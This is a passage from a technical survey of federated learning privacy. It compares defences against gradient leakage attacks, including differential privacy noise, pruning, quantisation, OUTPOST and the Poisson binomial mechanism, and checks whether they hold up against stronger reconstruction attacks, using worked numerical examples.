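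The problem is that S depends on the private data. Suppose a batch contains four ordinary examples with gradient norms of 0.1 and a patient with a rare condition whose gradient norm is 4. With z = 6, the client adds noise with a standard deviation of 24. Without the patient, the standard deviation would be 0.6. The chance of a noise value larger than 5 in either direction is 83% with the patient and less than one in a quadrillion without. Differential privacy at ε = 0.823 allows the patient's presence to make such a value at most about 2.3 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ.

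The server could detect the difference even after many local steps. If the patient's record appears in only one of 100 steps, the accumulated noise is about 25 instead of 6, ignoring the learning rate. The server can measure this from the spread of values across thousands of weights.

The standard Gaussian mechanism requires a sensitivity that holds for every possible pair of neighbouring datasets. Wei and colleagues give this definition, but the largest norm in one batch doesn't satisfy it. Their separate proof for the adaptive version doesn't fix this, because it uses non-Gaussian noise, a convex loss, which deep networks don't have, and a gradient limit S fixed in advance.

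The 97.9% accuracy therefore does not show what a model can achieve with a guarantee of ε = 0.823. Among the per-example methods, the relevant figure is Fed-CDP's 95.6%. The dynamic version of *Model Cloaking* has the same flaw, as it takes the sensitivity from the norm of the client's own update.

A client can still reduce its noise over time if it fixes the schedule before training, because the noise level then reveals nothing about the data. Wei and colleagues tried four such schedules for the noise multiplier, starting at 15 and ending near 5. The best reached 98.3% accuracy on MNIST, slightly above training without privacy. But these runs also used the batch-dependent S, so they don't show how well a fixed schedule works by itself.

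The adaptive method also weakens protection at the third leak point. Fed-CDP can add noise to each layer as soon as its gradient is ready, but Fed-αCDP must first compute gradient norms for every layer and example in the batch. Until then, gradients without noise remain in memory, where an attacker inside the client could read them.

### Central and local noise

The server adds the noise in central differential privacy, and each client adds it in local differential privacy. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) describes the local form as the strongest, because each client protects its update before sending it.

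Local noise reduces accuracy more than central noise does. In the earlier example with C = 0.5 and z ≈ 9.7, 100 clients each added their own noise, which left noise of size 0.48 on each entry of the average. With central noise, the server adds noise of size 4.8 once, to the sum of the updates, which leaves 0.048 on each entry of the average.

*Does Differential Privacy Really Protect Federated Learning From Gradient Leakage Attacks?* (2024) directly compares local and central noise. Local noise with a reasonable privacy guarantee stopped existing attacks, and so did central noise combined with per-layer clipping. Both kept a workable balance between privacy and accuracy in shallow networks, but not in deeper ones such as ResNets.

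The same study then built an attack that accounts for clipping and needs no extra information. It broke the protection of central differential privacy and weakened that of local differential privacy. Clipping had probably stopped the earlier attacks in the central case, where clients usually clip their updates and the server adds the noise, so the server receives clipped updates without noise.

Suppose two layers have gradients of lengths 3 and 0.5, and the client clips each to a maximum length of 1. The first gradient is now twice as long as the second instead of six times as long, which misleads an attack that compares whole gradients. An attacker can remove this mismatch by clipping the dummy gradient in the same way. Local noise is harder to counter because the attacker doesn't know which random numbers the client drew.

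Secure aggregation offers a compromise. This cryptographic protocol lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but no individual update. In the example, each of the 100 clients could then add noise of only 0.48 to its update. The sum would have noise of 4.8, and the average 0.048, as with central noise. Chen, Özgür and Kairouz (2022), in *The Poisson binomial mechanism for secure and private federated learning*, call this distributed differential privacy. They point out that its guarantee is weaker than that of local differential privacy because it requires the server to follow the protocol.

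### Compress first or add noise first?

Clients can also combine compression with differential privacy noise, but the order matters. If the client adds noise first and then prunes, the pruning is post-processing, so it cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, but it can remove much of the useful signal. When the noise is much larger than the gradient, the largest entries are mostly those with the largest noise. Keeping the top 1% leaves entries whose noise averages 2.9σ in magnitude, compared with 0.8σ across the whole update.

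Pruning before adding noise keeps the entries that matter most for training, but which entries are kept depends on the private data. If the client then adds noise only to those entries and sends their positions openly, the positions can leak information. *OLIVE* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) tested how much they leak, assuming that the server processes updates inside a secure hardware enclave and that the attacker can see only which memory locations the enclave uses. These locations reveal the positions of the entries but not their values.

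The clients trained on CIFAR-100, held two of the 100 classes each, and sent the largest 1.25% of their entries. The attacker trained a classifier on public data to predict classes from the positions of the entries sent, and identified a client's classes with about 90% accuracy or better. Adding noise to the values would not have affected this attack because it used only the positions.

A client can avoid the leak by adding noise to every entry after pruning, including the zeros, but then the update is no longer sparse and takes as much bandwidth as before. It could also choose the positions privately, and *sqSGD* (2022) considers doing this by adding Laplace noise of scale 2Uk/ε to each entry before selecting the top k. If entries lie between −U and U, selecting 1,000 of them at ε = 1 requires noise with a scale 2,000 times the largest possible entry. Clients in the paper therefore choose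 positions at random, which reveals nothing about the data. Kato and colleagues note that models train less well with random selection than with magnitude pruning, especially when clients send less than 1% of their entries.

Cryptography can also hide the positions. Ordinary secure aggregation needs all clients to send entries at the same positions, which is impractical with magnitude pruning because clients' largest entries rarely coincide. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) combines magnitude pruning with differential privacy and secret sharing, which splits each client's data into pieces that individually reveal nothing. Its system, Clover, protects both the values and the positions.

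### Three combined mechanisms

Quantisation avoids the problem of positions because the client sends every entry. *Leakage-Resilient and Carbon-Neutral Aggregation Featuring the Federated AI-enabled Critical Infrastructure* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents compressed differentially private aggregation, in which the client quantises its gradient, writes the result in binary and flips some of the bits at random. A mask determines which bits the client may flip.

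The effect depends heavily on which bit changes. With simple 8-bit rounding, the first weight gradient in the single-neuron example, 0.45, becomes 114, or 01110010 in binary. Flipping the last bit gives 115, and division then recovers the first input as 0.906, close to the true 0.9. Flipping the second bit gives 50, and the recovered input falls to 0.394.

Deng and colleagues report that the method halved communication with little effect on accuracy. Reconstructed images had a perceptual error of 0.732, and an attack on text recovered no words. They assume an honest-but-curious server that knows the correct labels. They also give a proof of differential privacy, but bits outside the mask reach the server unflipped. The guarantee for a whole update therefore depends on which bits and layers the client selects.

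Gradient Dropout is simpler and has no differential privacy guarantee. *Safeguarding Federated Learning from Data Reconstruction Attacks via Gradient Dropout* (Sotthiwat, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping each gradient entry with probability p and replacing the others with Gaussian noise. It divides the kept entries by p so that the update stays correct on average. The noise is meant to prevent an attacker from telling which entries are real.

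If the client in the single-neuron example uses p = 0.6 and keeps the first and third weight gradients and the bias gradient, it sends them as 0.75, 0.50 and 0.83. The scaling cancels in the division, so the server still recovers 0.9 and 0.6 exactly. Noise at the level used in the experiments, σ = 0.005, would be easy to spot next to these numbers. The decoys work only if they are about as large as the real entries, whose size can vary from layer to layer.

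Sotthiwat and colleagues prove that the altered gradient stays at least a certain distance from the true one. Despite this bound, an attacker might still work out which entries are real and compare only those.

Their experiments look much better for the defence. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three clients and reached 88% accuracy, against 89% without a defence. The SSIM of reconstructions from batches of eight images stayed below 0.2. The method they label DP-SGD reached only 72% with noise of σ = 0.005, but it used no clipping, so it was really random noise.

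The size of this advantage is hard to explain. At p = 0.1, Gradient Dropout replaces 90% of the entries with noise of the same σ as random noise, so it adds 90% as much noise variance and also discards most of the gradient. Yet it lost only about 3 points of accuracy, compared with 17 for random noise. The two methods may have differed in some other way, such as when the clients applied the noise.

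The Poisson binomial mechanism of Chen, Özgür and Kairouz has a firmer mathematical basis. It combines compression and privacy in a single random step. For an entry x between −c and c, the client computes the probability

p = 1/2 + θx/c,

where θ is at most 1/4. It then flips a coin that lands heads with probability p, repeats this m times and sends the number of heads. Secure aggregation gives the server only the total number of heads from all n clients, which it converts into an estimate of the average entry:

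(c / mnθ) · (total − mn/2).

If x = 0.3, c = 0.5, θ = 1/4 and m = 1, the client sends a 1 with probability 0.65 and a 0 otherwise. A single 1 gives an estimate of +1 and a single 0 gives −1, both far from 0.3. But if 10,000 clients have the same entry, the estimate of the average has a standard deviation of only about 0.01. The clients' bits sum to at most 10,000, so each entry needs 14 bits during aggregation instead of the usual 32.

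Real updates have many entries of different sizes, so the client first transforms its update to spread its length evenly, so that no single entry is large. Chen and colleagues prove that the mechanism then has privacy and accuracy of the same order as centrally added Gaussian noise.

Earlier mechanisms added random whole numbers to a quantised update. Stronger privacy needed larger noise, which took more bits to send. Secure aggregation also uses arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so a very large noise value can come back as a small one and bias the average. *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024), a review of the field, explains that the Poisson binomial mechanism avoids this bias because its output is bounded. The mechanism also needs fewer bits as the privacy guarantee gets stronger, because m can be smaller.

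The mechanism protects the first leak point only if the server performs secure aggregation faithfully. Each client adds just enough randomness to make the total private, so individual messages are much less protected if the server obtains them. The client encodes its update after local training, so the gradients computed during training remain exposed.

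## How much perturbation is needed

After deciding where to apply its defence, a client must perturb the gradient enough to protect its data without ruining the model. Published recommendations are hard to compare because researchers measure perturbation strength in different units and often don't report the size of the gradient they perturbed.

### Putting the units on one footing

Some studies report the variance of the noise and others report its standard deviation, σ. Zhu and colleagues needed a variance of 0.01 (σ = 0.1) to stop their attack. Xue and colleagues tested a σ of 0.01, a variance of only 0.0001. Chen and colleagues use a third measure, the Frobenius norm of the noise's covariance matrix, which equals σ²√d when all d entries receive noise of equal variance. On a network with 120,000 weights, their noise scale of 0.1 corresponds to a σ of about 0.017.

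The table converts each unit, using the five-number update from the single-neuron example, whose norm is 0.753.

| Reported quantity | Conversion | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Variance v | σ = √v | v = 0.01 gives σ = 0.1 |
| Laplace scale b | σ = √2 · b | b = 0.07 gives σ ≈ 0.1 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | ‖g‖² / (dσ²) | σ = 0.1 gives about 11, or 10.5 decibels |
| Pruning ratio | None; measure ‖φ(g) − g‖ / ‖g‖ | 40% moves the update by 21% of its length |
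| Privacy budget (ε, δ) | Accounting gives z, then σ = zC | One release at ε = 0.5, with C = 0.5, gives σ ≈ 4.8 |

A pruning ratio does not correspond to a fixed perturbation size because it is a share of the number of entries, regardless of their size. If two of ten entries hold 99% of a gradient's squared length, magnitude pruning at 80% moves the gradient by 10% of its length. If all ten entries are equal, the same ratio moves it by 89%.

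σ also means little without the gradient's norm and the number of weights. In the five-number example, σ = 0.1 adds noise with a norm about 30% of the update's. Over a million weights, the same σ gives noise with a norm of about 100, which is ten times the gradient's norm if that norm is 10, and a thousand times if it is 0.1.

Relative length is a reasonable guide to how much a perturbation harms training, but a poor guide to privacy. Clipping the five-number update to C = 0.5 moves it by 34% of its length but hides nothing. Noise of norm 100 also obstructs an attacker less than its size suggests, because it is spread over a million directions and measures only 0.1 in any one of them. If the attacker is choosing between two candidate images whose gradients are 1 apart, only the noise along the line between those gradients matters, and the best possible test almost always picks the right image.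 Practical attacks, which have to search for the image, may fail with much less noise. Random noise is still inefficient in large networks, because all of it harms training but an ideal attacker has to overcome only a small part of it.

### The thresholds of 2020

In their 2020 evaluation framework, Wei and colleagues looked for the point at which each defence starts to work. They attacked 100 images per dataset, using ten random starting points for each image, at pruning ratios from 1% to 90%. Clients stored the gradient entries they did not send, as in Lin and colleagues' method.

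| Dataset (classes) | Network | Attack always succeeded up to | Attack always failed from | SSIM at that ratio | Accuracy: unpruned, then at that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10) | LeNet | 30% | 40% | 0.889 | 95.7%, 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | ResNet-20 | 40% | 50% | 0.523 | 86.3%, 86.8% |
| LFW (106) | LeNet | 80% | 90% | 0.004 | 69.5%, 67.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | ResNet-20 | 80% | 90% | 0.016 | 67.0%, 66.8% |

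(Wei and colleagues write that the attack still worked at 90% on LFW and CIFAR-100, but their own results show it failing on every image.)

The thresholds for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are too optimistic. The attack counted as a failure if it had not converged after 300 iterations, but at 40% pruning the failed reconstructions of MNIST digits still had a structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals of 0.889. The score dropped to about 0.43 only at 70% pruning, and stayed there at higher ratios. On CIFAR-10, SSIM was 0.523 at 50% and close to zero at 70%. By this measure, both datasets needed a pruning ratio between 50% and 70%.

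Wei and colleagues tested noise only on CIFAR-100 and LFW. Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.001 left the SSIM at about 0.86 on both. A variance of 0.01 reduced it to below 0.02 and lowered accuracy by about 6 points. Laplace noise of the same variance protected equally well but lowered accuracy by 9 to 10 points. (They label this variance "10e-2", which means 0.1 in computer notation, so the standard deviation may have been 0.32 instead of 0.1.) In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a variance of 0.01 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 31 points, so the accuracy lost at a given noise level varies between experiments as much as the protection does.

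A pruning threshold measured on one dataset does not reliably predict the threshold for another. Wei and colleagues used the same type of network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size, but the attack still worked with up to 40% pruning on CIFAR-10 and up to 80% on CIFAR-100. They suggest that with more classes, the informative part of the gradient is concentrated in fewer entries. If so, pruning 80% of the entries removes less of what the attacker needs, as in the ten-entry example above. The extra output weights can't be the whole reason, since going from 10 to 100 classes adds fewer than 6,000 weights to a network of roughly 270,000. The threshold for a single dataset also varies with the network and the attack. In tests by Xue and colleagues, the attack still recovered recognisable CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-18 after 80% pruning.

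### What changes the requirement

**Batch size.** In a batch of B examples, each contributes 1/B of the average gradient. If the server knows nine of the ten examples in a batch and has two candidates for the tenth, whose gradients are 0.1 apart, the two possible averages differ by 0.01. With noise of σ = 0.01, the server then has a 69% chance of choosing correctly, the same as with σ = 0.1 for a single example. Even without noise, the success rate of Wei and colleagues' attack on LFW fell from 100% for single images to 76% for batches of 8 and 13% for batches of 16. Du and colleagues tried batches of up to 100 and resolutions from 32×32 to 512×512, and found that attacks worked well only for batches below about 30 and resolutions below 64×64.

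**Local steps.** In Wei and colleagues' tests, the attack's success rate after ten local steps was 44% on CIFAR-100, 29% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on LFW. On MNIST it fell to zero after seven. Du and colleagues found that knowing the client's batch size gave the attacker almost no benefit, although in theory it should make local steps less of an obstacle. After one epoch of ten batches on CIFAR-10, the perceptual error was 0.143 with that knowledge and 0.145 without it. Guo and colleagues, who used five epochs, found a large benefit from knowing the client's settings. The number of epochs may explain the disagreement, because an attacker who simulates training gains when the same images are reused.

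**Stage of training.** As the model improves, its errors shrink and the gradients of different inputs move closer together. If the neuron's error falls from 0.5 to 0.05, a σ of 0.01 protects as well as 0.1 did before. Du and colleagues attacked nine image networks over 100 rounds of training, and on one, VGG-11, reconstructions stayed below 10 decibels after about 15 rounds. *CENSOR* (2025) reports that most of the five attacks it tested succeeded only early in training, and that only one, which uses an image generator, still produced high-quality pictures after the first few epochs. The generator may have based those later pictures more on a leaked label than on leaked details of the image. A client could therefore reduce its noise over time, on a schedule fixed in advance.

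**Model width and design.** Wei and colleagues doubled the number of filters in every convolutional layer to attack larger images, then reconstructed 128×128 faces and a 512×512 chest X-ray. The single-neuron example suggests that width helps an attacker because each extra neuron can send another noisy copy of the input. With ten neurons that have the same input and the same error, averaging the copies would reduce the error on each recovered input from about 0.2 to 0.06. The client would need about three times as much noise to compensate.

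An attacker may also need only a small part of the gradient. Du and colleagues attacked GoogleNet, an image network with blocks of parallel filters, using only the gradient of the first block, which holds 2.27% of the weights. The reconstruction's perceptual error was 0.088, compared with 0.205 when they matched the whole gradient. Pruning 90% of the network could leave most of such a block intact. The order of operations in a network also affects leakage. Valadi and colleagues compared two ResNet-18s of equal depth and width, and recovered recognisable content only from the one that normalises its signals before each convolution rather than after.

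**Prior knowledge.** Suppose the client wants the attacker's error on each input in the single-neuron example to be at least 0.2. By the Cramér–Rao bound, σ = 0.1 is enough against an attacker with no prior knowledge. If the attacker knows each input to within a standard deviation of 0.3, σ has to rise to about 0.13. If that standard deviation is below 0.2, no amount of noise can raise the error to 0.2.

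Valadi and colleagues measured how much the attack's starting point matters by beginning the search from the true image mixed with random noise. The attack succeeded from any starting point on two of the five networks, but on the other three it produced a good image only when it started close to the true one. Much of the image quality on those three networks came from what the attacker already knew, which the client can't remove by perturbing its gradient.

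Prior knowledge can also arrive alongside the gradient. Batch normalisation layers rescale their signals by the mean and variance of the current batch, and clients often send the server a running average of these statistics. By default, each new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch's value. The server knows the old average because it sent it out, so it can compute

batch mean = 10 × (new average) − 9 × (old average).

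If the running average moves from 0.50 to 0.53, the batch mean was exactly 0.80. On the vulnerable ResNet-18, using these exact values instead of the running averages raised the SSIM from 0.030 to 0.054. A client that perturbs its gradient but sends accurate statistics still gives an attacker this information.

### The argument for perturbing less

Wang, Hugh and Li argue in *More than Enough is Too Much* (2023) that standard defences perturb updates more than real systems need, because researchers tested them against attacks in unrealistic conditions. A client that trains on 500 images for five epochs in batches of 32 takes 80 local steps, whereas most attacks assume one. Clients often also use momentum and a changing learning rate, which make the update harder to reverse. They tend to hold many images of a few classes, which makes labels harder to infer.

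Wang and colleagues' most specific objection is that the code for several well-known attacks draws the starting weights from between −0.5 and 0.5. PyTorch, which the code uses, defaults to a narrower range of ±1/√n for a layer with n inputs, or ±0.036 for 768 inputs. Weights drawn from a wider range produce larger and more revealing gradients. When Wang and colleagues used the default weights, their reconstructions of a CIFAR-10 image were very noisy, and with a pretrained network they were barely recognisable.

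In the 2024 journal version of *More Than Enough Is Too Much*, Wang, Hugh and Li found that the code for Geiping and colleagues' attack computes the client's gradient with the network in evaluation mode, in which batch normalisation uses stored averages. Clients actually train in training mode, in which it uses the current batch. Once Wang, Hugh and Li corrected this, the attack recovered almost nothing from untrained ResNets. Pretrained ResNets still leaked a little, such as the shape of a four-legged animal from a batch of eight images. These networks therefore leaked more later in training, the reverse of the usual pattern. Valadi and colleagues likewise found that their more resistant ResNet-18 became vulnerable in evaluation mode.

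### How OUTPOST works

Wang and colleagues propose a lighter defence called OUTPOST, which concentrates on the early local steps. At local step i, the client

1. decides at random whether to perturb the gradient, with probability 1/(1 + 0.1i), except that it always perturbs the first step;
2. if so, sets the smallest 80% of the entries in each layer to zero;
3. then adds Gaussian noise to the 40% of entries that matter most to the model's predictions, with σ equal to 0.8 times the variance of that layer's weights.

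The probability of perturbing a step is 50% at step 10 and 11% at step 80, so a client that takes 80 steps perturbs about 22 of them. OUTPOST perturbs less often than standard defences, but its perturbations are not small. The client estimates an entry's importance from its squared gradient. If that estimate comes from the current batch alone, the noise falls on the 20% of entries that survived pruning and on the largest 20% that did not.

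To test accuracy, Wang and colleagues simulated 100 clients with differing data, with ten taking part in each round. OUTPOST lowered accuracy by 3.28% on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and by 2.19% on CIFAR-10. Training took 3.54% and 1.47% longer, respectively. They compared OUTPOST with a method they call differential privacy, which added Laplace noise with a variance of 0.1 (σ = 0.32), but they mention no clipping or privacy budget. That method reached only 91.5% and 83.1% of the undefended accuracy. Its σ is about three times the value that stopped the attack of Zhu and colleagues, so less noise might have protected the data with a smaller loss of accuracy.

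The leakage tests were run in the first round, with the wide starting weights that favour the attacker. The table gives the highest SSIM from ten trials of Geiping and colleagues' attack, which is the worst result for the defence.

| Client's data | No defence | 80% pruning | Laplace noise | OUTPOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, one image | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.065 | 0.016 |
| EMNIST, two images in two steps | 0.70 | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
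| CIFAR-10, one image | 0.99 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-10, one batch of 16 | 0.30 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

OUTPOST clearly improved on plain pruning only for the single EMNIST image. On CIFAR-10, pruning alone had already reduced the score to almost nothing.

A bigger problem is that the leakage and accuracy tests probably used very different amounts of noise. OUTPOST sets its noise by the variance of the weights. With weights between −0.5 and 0.5, that variance is 0.083 and σ is 0.067. With PyTorch's default weights, a layer with 768 inputs has a variance of 0.00043 and a σ of about 0.00035, which is 192 times smaller. Wang and colleagues designed the accuracy test to resemble production, so it presumably started from the default weights. The defence that lost little accuracy may therefore have been mostly occasional pruning. The 2024 version gives some evidence that OUTPOST also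 works with ordinary weights. On a pretrained ResNet-18, OUTPOST made reconstructions visibly worse than plain pruning did, though heavy noise hid the images best.

### Evidence on realistic leakage

Several studies of images suggest that realistic training leaks little. Du and colleagues simulated 100 clients and found that sending 2 bits per entry stopped the attacks they tried and lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 by at most 5%.

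Valadi and colleagues examined why attacks on modern image networks fail. Their test follows a straight line from random noise to the true image. At each point, it compares a step towards the image with ten random steps of the same length, to see which brings the gradient closest to that of the true image. For three object detectors in training mode, one of the random steps did best 88% to 97% of the time. An attacker starting from noise would therefore have had almost no guidance towards the image, which suggests that a better optimiser alone wouldn't make the attack succeed. However, the test covers only one path from each starting point, and they leave open whether their conclusions apply to other kinds of data.

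Many local steps probably don't protect text, and the 80 steps that protect a photograph may do almost nothing for a sentence. Li and Li attacked GPT-2 after clients had trained on film reviews for several epochs in batches of four. Their reconstructions scored 99.1 out of 100 for word overlap after two epochs, 95.3 after ten and 95.7 after twenty. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its original value raised the ten-epoch score to 99.8. Language models usually train with small learning rates, so the weights barely move between local steps, and the total update stays close to a multiple of a single gradient.

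Small images are also at risk from an attacker who simulates local training, as Dimitrov and colleagues did. The case for light perturbation is therefore strongest for large photographs and modern image networks. Operators who train on text or small images shouldn't rely on it.

### Dividing the perturbation among the weights

OUTPOST varies the perturbation between steps and layers. Chen and colleagues go further and calculate a separate noise level for every entry of the gradient. Their method weighs two quantities. The first is the total Fisher information about the input, which with a separate noise level for each entry is

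Σ ‖∇ₓgᵢ‖² / σᵢ²,

where gᵢ is one entry of the gradient, σᵢ is the noise on it and ‖∇ₓgᵢ‖ is its sensitivity, meaning how strongly it reacts to a change in the input. The second is the damage to training, measured by how much the noise makes the improvement in the loss vary from step to step:

Σ gᵢ²σᵢ².

For a fixed amount of damage, the revealed information is smallest when

σᵢ² = λ · ‖∇ₓgᵢ‖ / |gᵢ|,

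where λ sets the overall noise level. An entry receives more noise if it is sensitive to the input, and less if it is large and therefore important to training.

In the single-neuron example, all four weight gradients have a sensitivity of 0.5 if the attacker knows the neuron's error. The table compares equal noise with optimal noise that does the same damage.

| True input | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
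|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise: σ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Equal noise: error on recovered input | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Optimal noise: σ | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Optimal noise: error on recovered input | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The total information falls from 100 to 71, which raises the guaranteed mean squared error from 0.04 to 0.056 per input. The benefit is uneven, and the largest input becomes slightly easier to recover.

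The calculation also omits what the noise levels themselves reveal, since they depend on the private data, as in Fed-αCDP. The standard formula for Gaussian noise of varying size has an extra term for this. In the example it adds about 58, which brings the total to 129, higher than with equal noise. Chen and colleagues also derive a version that avoids the problem by setting the noise from averages over the whole data distribution, but it takes so much computation that they used the data-dependent version in their experiments. Because its noise levels depend on the private data, their "optimal DP-SGD" has no ordinary differential privacy guarantee.

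Optimal pruning follows the same logic. The client wants to keep as much of the gradient's squared length as possible while revealing as little as possible, so it prunes the entries with the largest values of

kᵢ = ‖∇ₓgᵢ‖ / |gᵢ|.

The paper's theorem has the client prune the smallest values, but its proof supports pruning the largest. In the single neuron, where every weight gradient is equally sensitive, pruning the largest values removes the same entries as magnitude pruning. The two methods differ only when sensitivity varies, as it does between the layers of a deeper network.

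Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with four clients and a network of 120,000 weights. Against the attack of Geiping and colleagues, on batches of 16 images, optimal pruning at 80% protected about as well as ordinary magnitude pruning at 90%, and the model learned faster. On CIFAR-10, optimal pruning at 70% balanced protection and utility better than ordinary pruning at 90%. This result is weaker evidence because they measured utility by the training loss on eight images after five steps, not by test accuracy.

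The main drawback is the extra computation. Estimating the sensitivities from ten random directions takes ten extra passes through the gradient calculation for every batch, and still leaves a typical error of about 45% in each squared sensitivity. Chen and colleagues suggest using one setting per layer or recalculating the settings less often.

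## Whether the protection survives stronger attacks

Researchers usually decide how much perturbation is enough by attacking an update and checking whether the reconstruction fails. It may fail because the perturbation removed information the attacker needs, or because the attack was too weak to use information that was still there. In the second case, the protection lasts only until someone designs a better attack.

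### When an attack fails

In the single-neuron example, plain division after 40% magnitude pruning gives (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0), which scores 16 decibels. An attacker who recognises the zeros as missing entries knows that the true inputs there lie between 0 and 0.6. Guessing the middle of that range gives (0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3), which scores 20 decibels. Both attacks use the same update and differ only in how they treat the zeros, though one of the two guesses is exactly right by luck.

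The same problem arose in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a 2018 conference. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker's search, and attackers can get round this.

Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland broke their own defence, PRECODE, a year after proposing it. PRECODE adds a layer inside the network that draws new random numbers every time an image passes through, so some of the dummy gradients keep changing and the attacker's search does not converge. Their attack, described in *Combining Variational Modeling with Partial Gradient Perturbation to Prevent Deep Gradient Leakage* (2022), ignores the gradients of the random layer and everything after it, and matches only those of the earlier layers. They repaired the defence by also perturbing some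 of the gradients, and report that the combination needs less perturbation than perturbing gradients alone.

A successful attack can also mislead if the target was unusually easy, and many of the stronger attacks have been tried on untrained networks or single images. Du and colleagues conclude that gradient leakage attacks pose only limited threats to practical systems. A fair comparison tests every defence against the strongest attack available in a realistic setting. Liu, Wang and colleagues at least aim to use the strongest attack in their comparison of defences.

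### Attacks on compressed updates

Yue and colleagues designed an attack for updates that a client has compressed or added noise to. The attacker is an honest-but-curious server with access to public images. It searches for a compact description of each image rather than for every pixel, then cleans up the result with a neural network trained to repair damaged photographs. For a 128×128 colour image, which has 49,152 values, the search converged faster with descriptions of 8,192, 2,048 or 512 numbers than with pixels.

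In their main experiment, the client trained a LeNet from random weights for five epochs on a batch of 16 photographs. These were 128×128-pixel images from ImageNet, a large and varied collection. The attack of Geiping and colleagues failed in this setting even without a defence, so almost any defence would have appeared to stop it.

The new attack recovered recognisable images from updates with 3 bits per entry, and from updates in which the client had pruned 95% of the entries. Signs alone revealed the main objects and the background's structure. The average SSIM for sign-only updates was 0.37, which Yue and colleagues think understates the likeness because the colours had shifted.

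Signs reveal more in a deep network than in the single-neuron example, where they showed only that all four inputs were positive. A deep network combines its inputs in many ways, and each combination gives the attacker another clue. Suppose that some gradient entries depended on the differences between pairs of inputs. Their signs would reveal the order of the four inputs of x by size (first, third, fourth, second), but not the contrast, because halving every difference leaves its sign unchanged. The reconstructed images did have low contrast, which Yue and colleagues corrected afterwards with a standard image-processing method.

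The attack has limits. With a batch of 128 images, the best reconstructions still showed meaningful content, but the worst were almost unrecognisable. Quality also fell during training, and by round 50 the images were hard to recognise. If the client holds only one batch, five epochs are only five local steps, compared with 80 in the more realistic setting of Wang and colleagues. Yue and colleagues also removed the batch normalisation layers from their networks.

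An attacker can use an image generator to fill in information missing from the update. *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that searches the images a generator can produce for the one whose gradient best matches the update. To account for the defence, the attack estimates the clipping bound from the length of each layer's gradient and the pruning ratio from the share of zeros, then clips and prunes its dummy gradients in the same way.

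They attacked one image at a time, after a single local step on an untrained ResNet-18. The table compares their attack with that of Geiping and colleagues by perceptual error (LPIPS), where lower means a more successful attack.

| Defence | Faces: older attack | Faces: generator | ImageNet: older attack | ImageNet: generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning, 90% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
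| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Clipping, C = 4 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The older attack, when used against pruning and noise, returned images that revealed little. The generator produced realistic pictures that resembled the originals but did not reproduce the exact face.

ARES, the malicious-server attack of Gong and colleagues, recovers images without a trained generator. It relies on the fact that a few numbers can describe most of a natural image. The server changes the model's weights but not its architecture, so a client that checks only the architecture would not notice. With a small convolutional network and no defence, the attack scored 105 decibels on batches of 32 ImageNet photographs. Rounding an image to the usual 256 levels per colour limits the score to about 59 decibels, so the recovered images were effectively exact copies.

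Quantisation and pruning made the ARES attack less accurate, and its reconstructions improved as the client sent more bits or kept more gradient entries. ARES still did better than an earlier malicious-server attack under both defences. Xue and colleagues found that 80% pruning almost completely stopped an attack by a malicious server, but that protection may not extend to newer attacks.

Honest-but-curious attacks have also improved. In Gong and colleagues' comparison without defences, the best one was from *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It scored 19 decibels on the same ImageNet task, compared with 11 for Geiping and colleagues' attack. Fan and colleagues' attack concentrates on the most informative parts of the gradient, so it might cope better with pruning, but Gong and colleagues did not test this in their comparison.

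### Attacks on noisy updates

Diffusion models learn to generate images by turning random noise into a clean picture step by step, which makes them a natural tool for attacking noisy updates. In *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the update to steer this process towards the client's image. They attacked single face photographs of 256×256 pixels, using a small convolutional network and a diffusion model trained on a different set of faces.

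| Noise variance | σ | PSNR of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.1 dB |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 28.0 dB |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 24.1 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 15.0 dB |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 9.0 dB |

Laplace noise gave almost the same results. At a variance of 0.01, the generator attack by Li and colleagues scored 13.9 decibels and the attack by Geiping and colleagues scored 11.3. The diffusion model outperformed the earlier generator by only about one decibel.

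The scores for noisy updates are also slightly too favourable to the attacker. During the diffusion process, the image first gets closer to the original, then drifts away as it begins to fit the noise. Meng and colleagues compared each intermediate image with the original and reported the best one, which a real attacker could not do without having the original.

The batch size and the network mattered as much as the noise. Without noise, the score fell from 41.1 decibels for one image to 12.1 for a batch of eight. A single face reconstructed from a ResNet-18's gradient scored 10.8 decibels without noise, lower than the small network's score with noise of variance 0.01. Meng and colleagues attribute this to how much a network's gradient changes when the image changes, which also determines the Fisher information.

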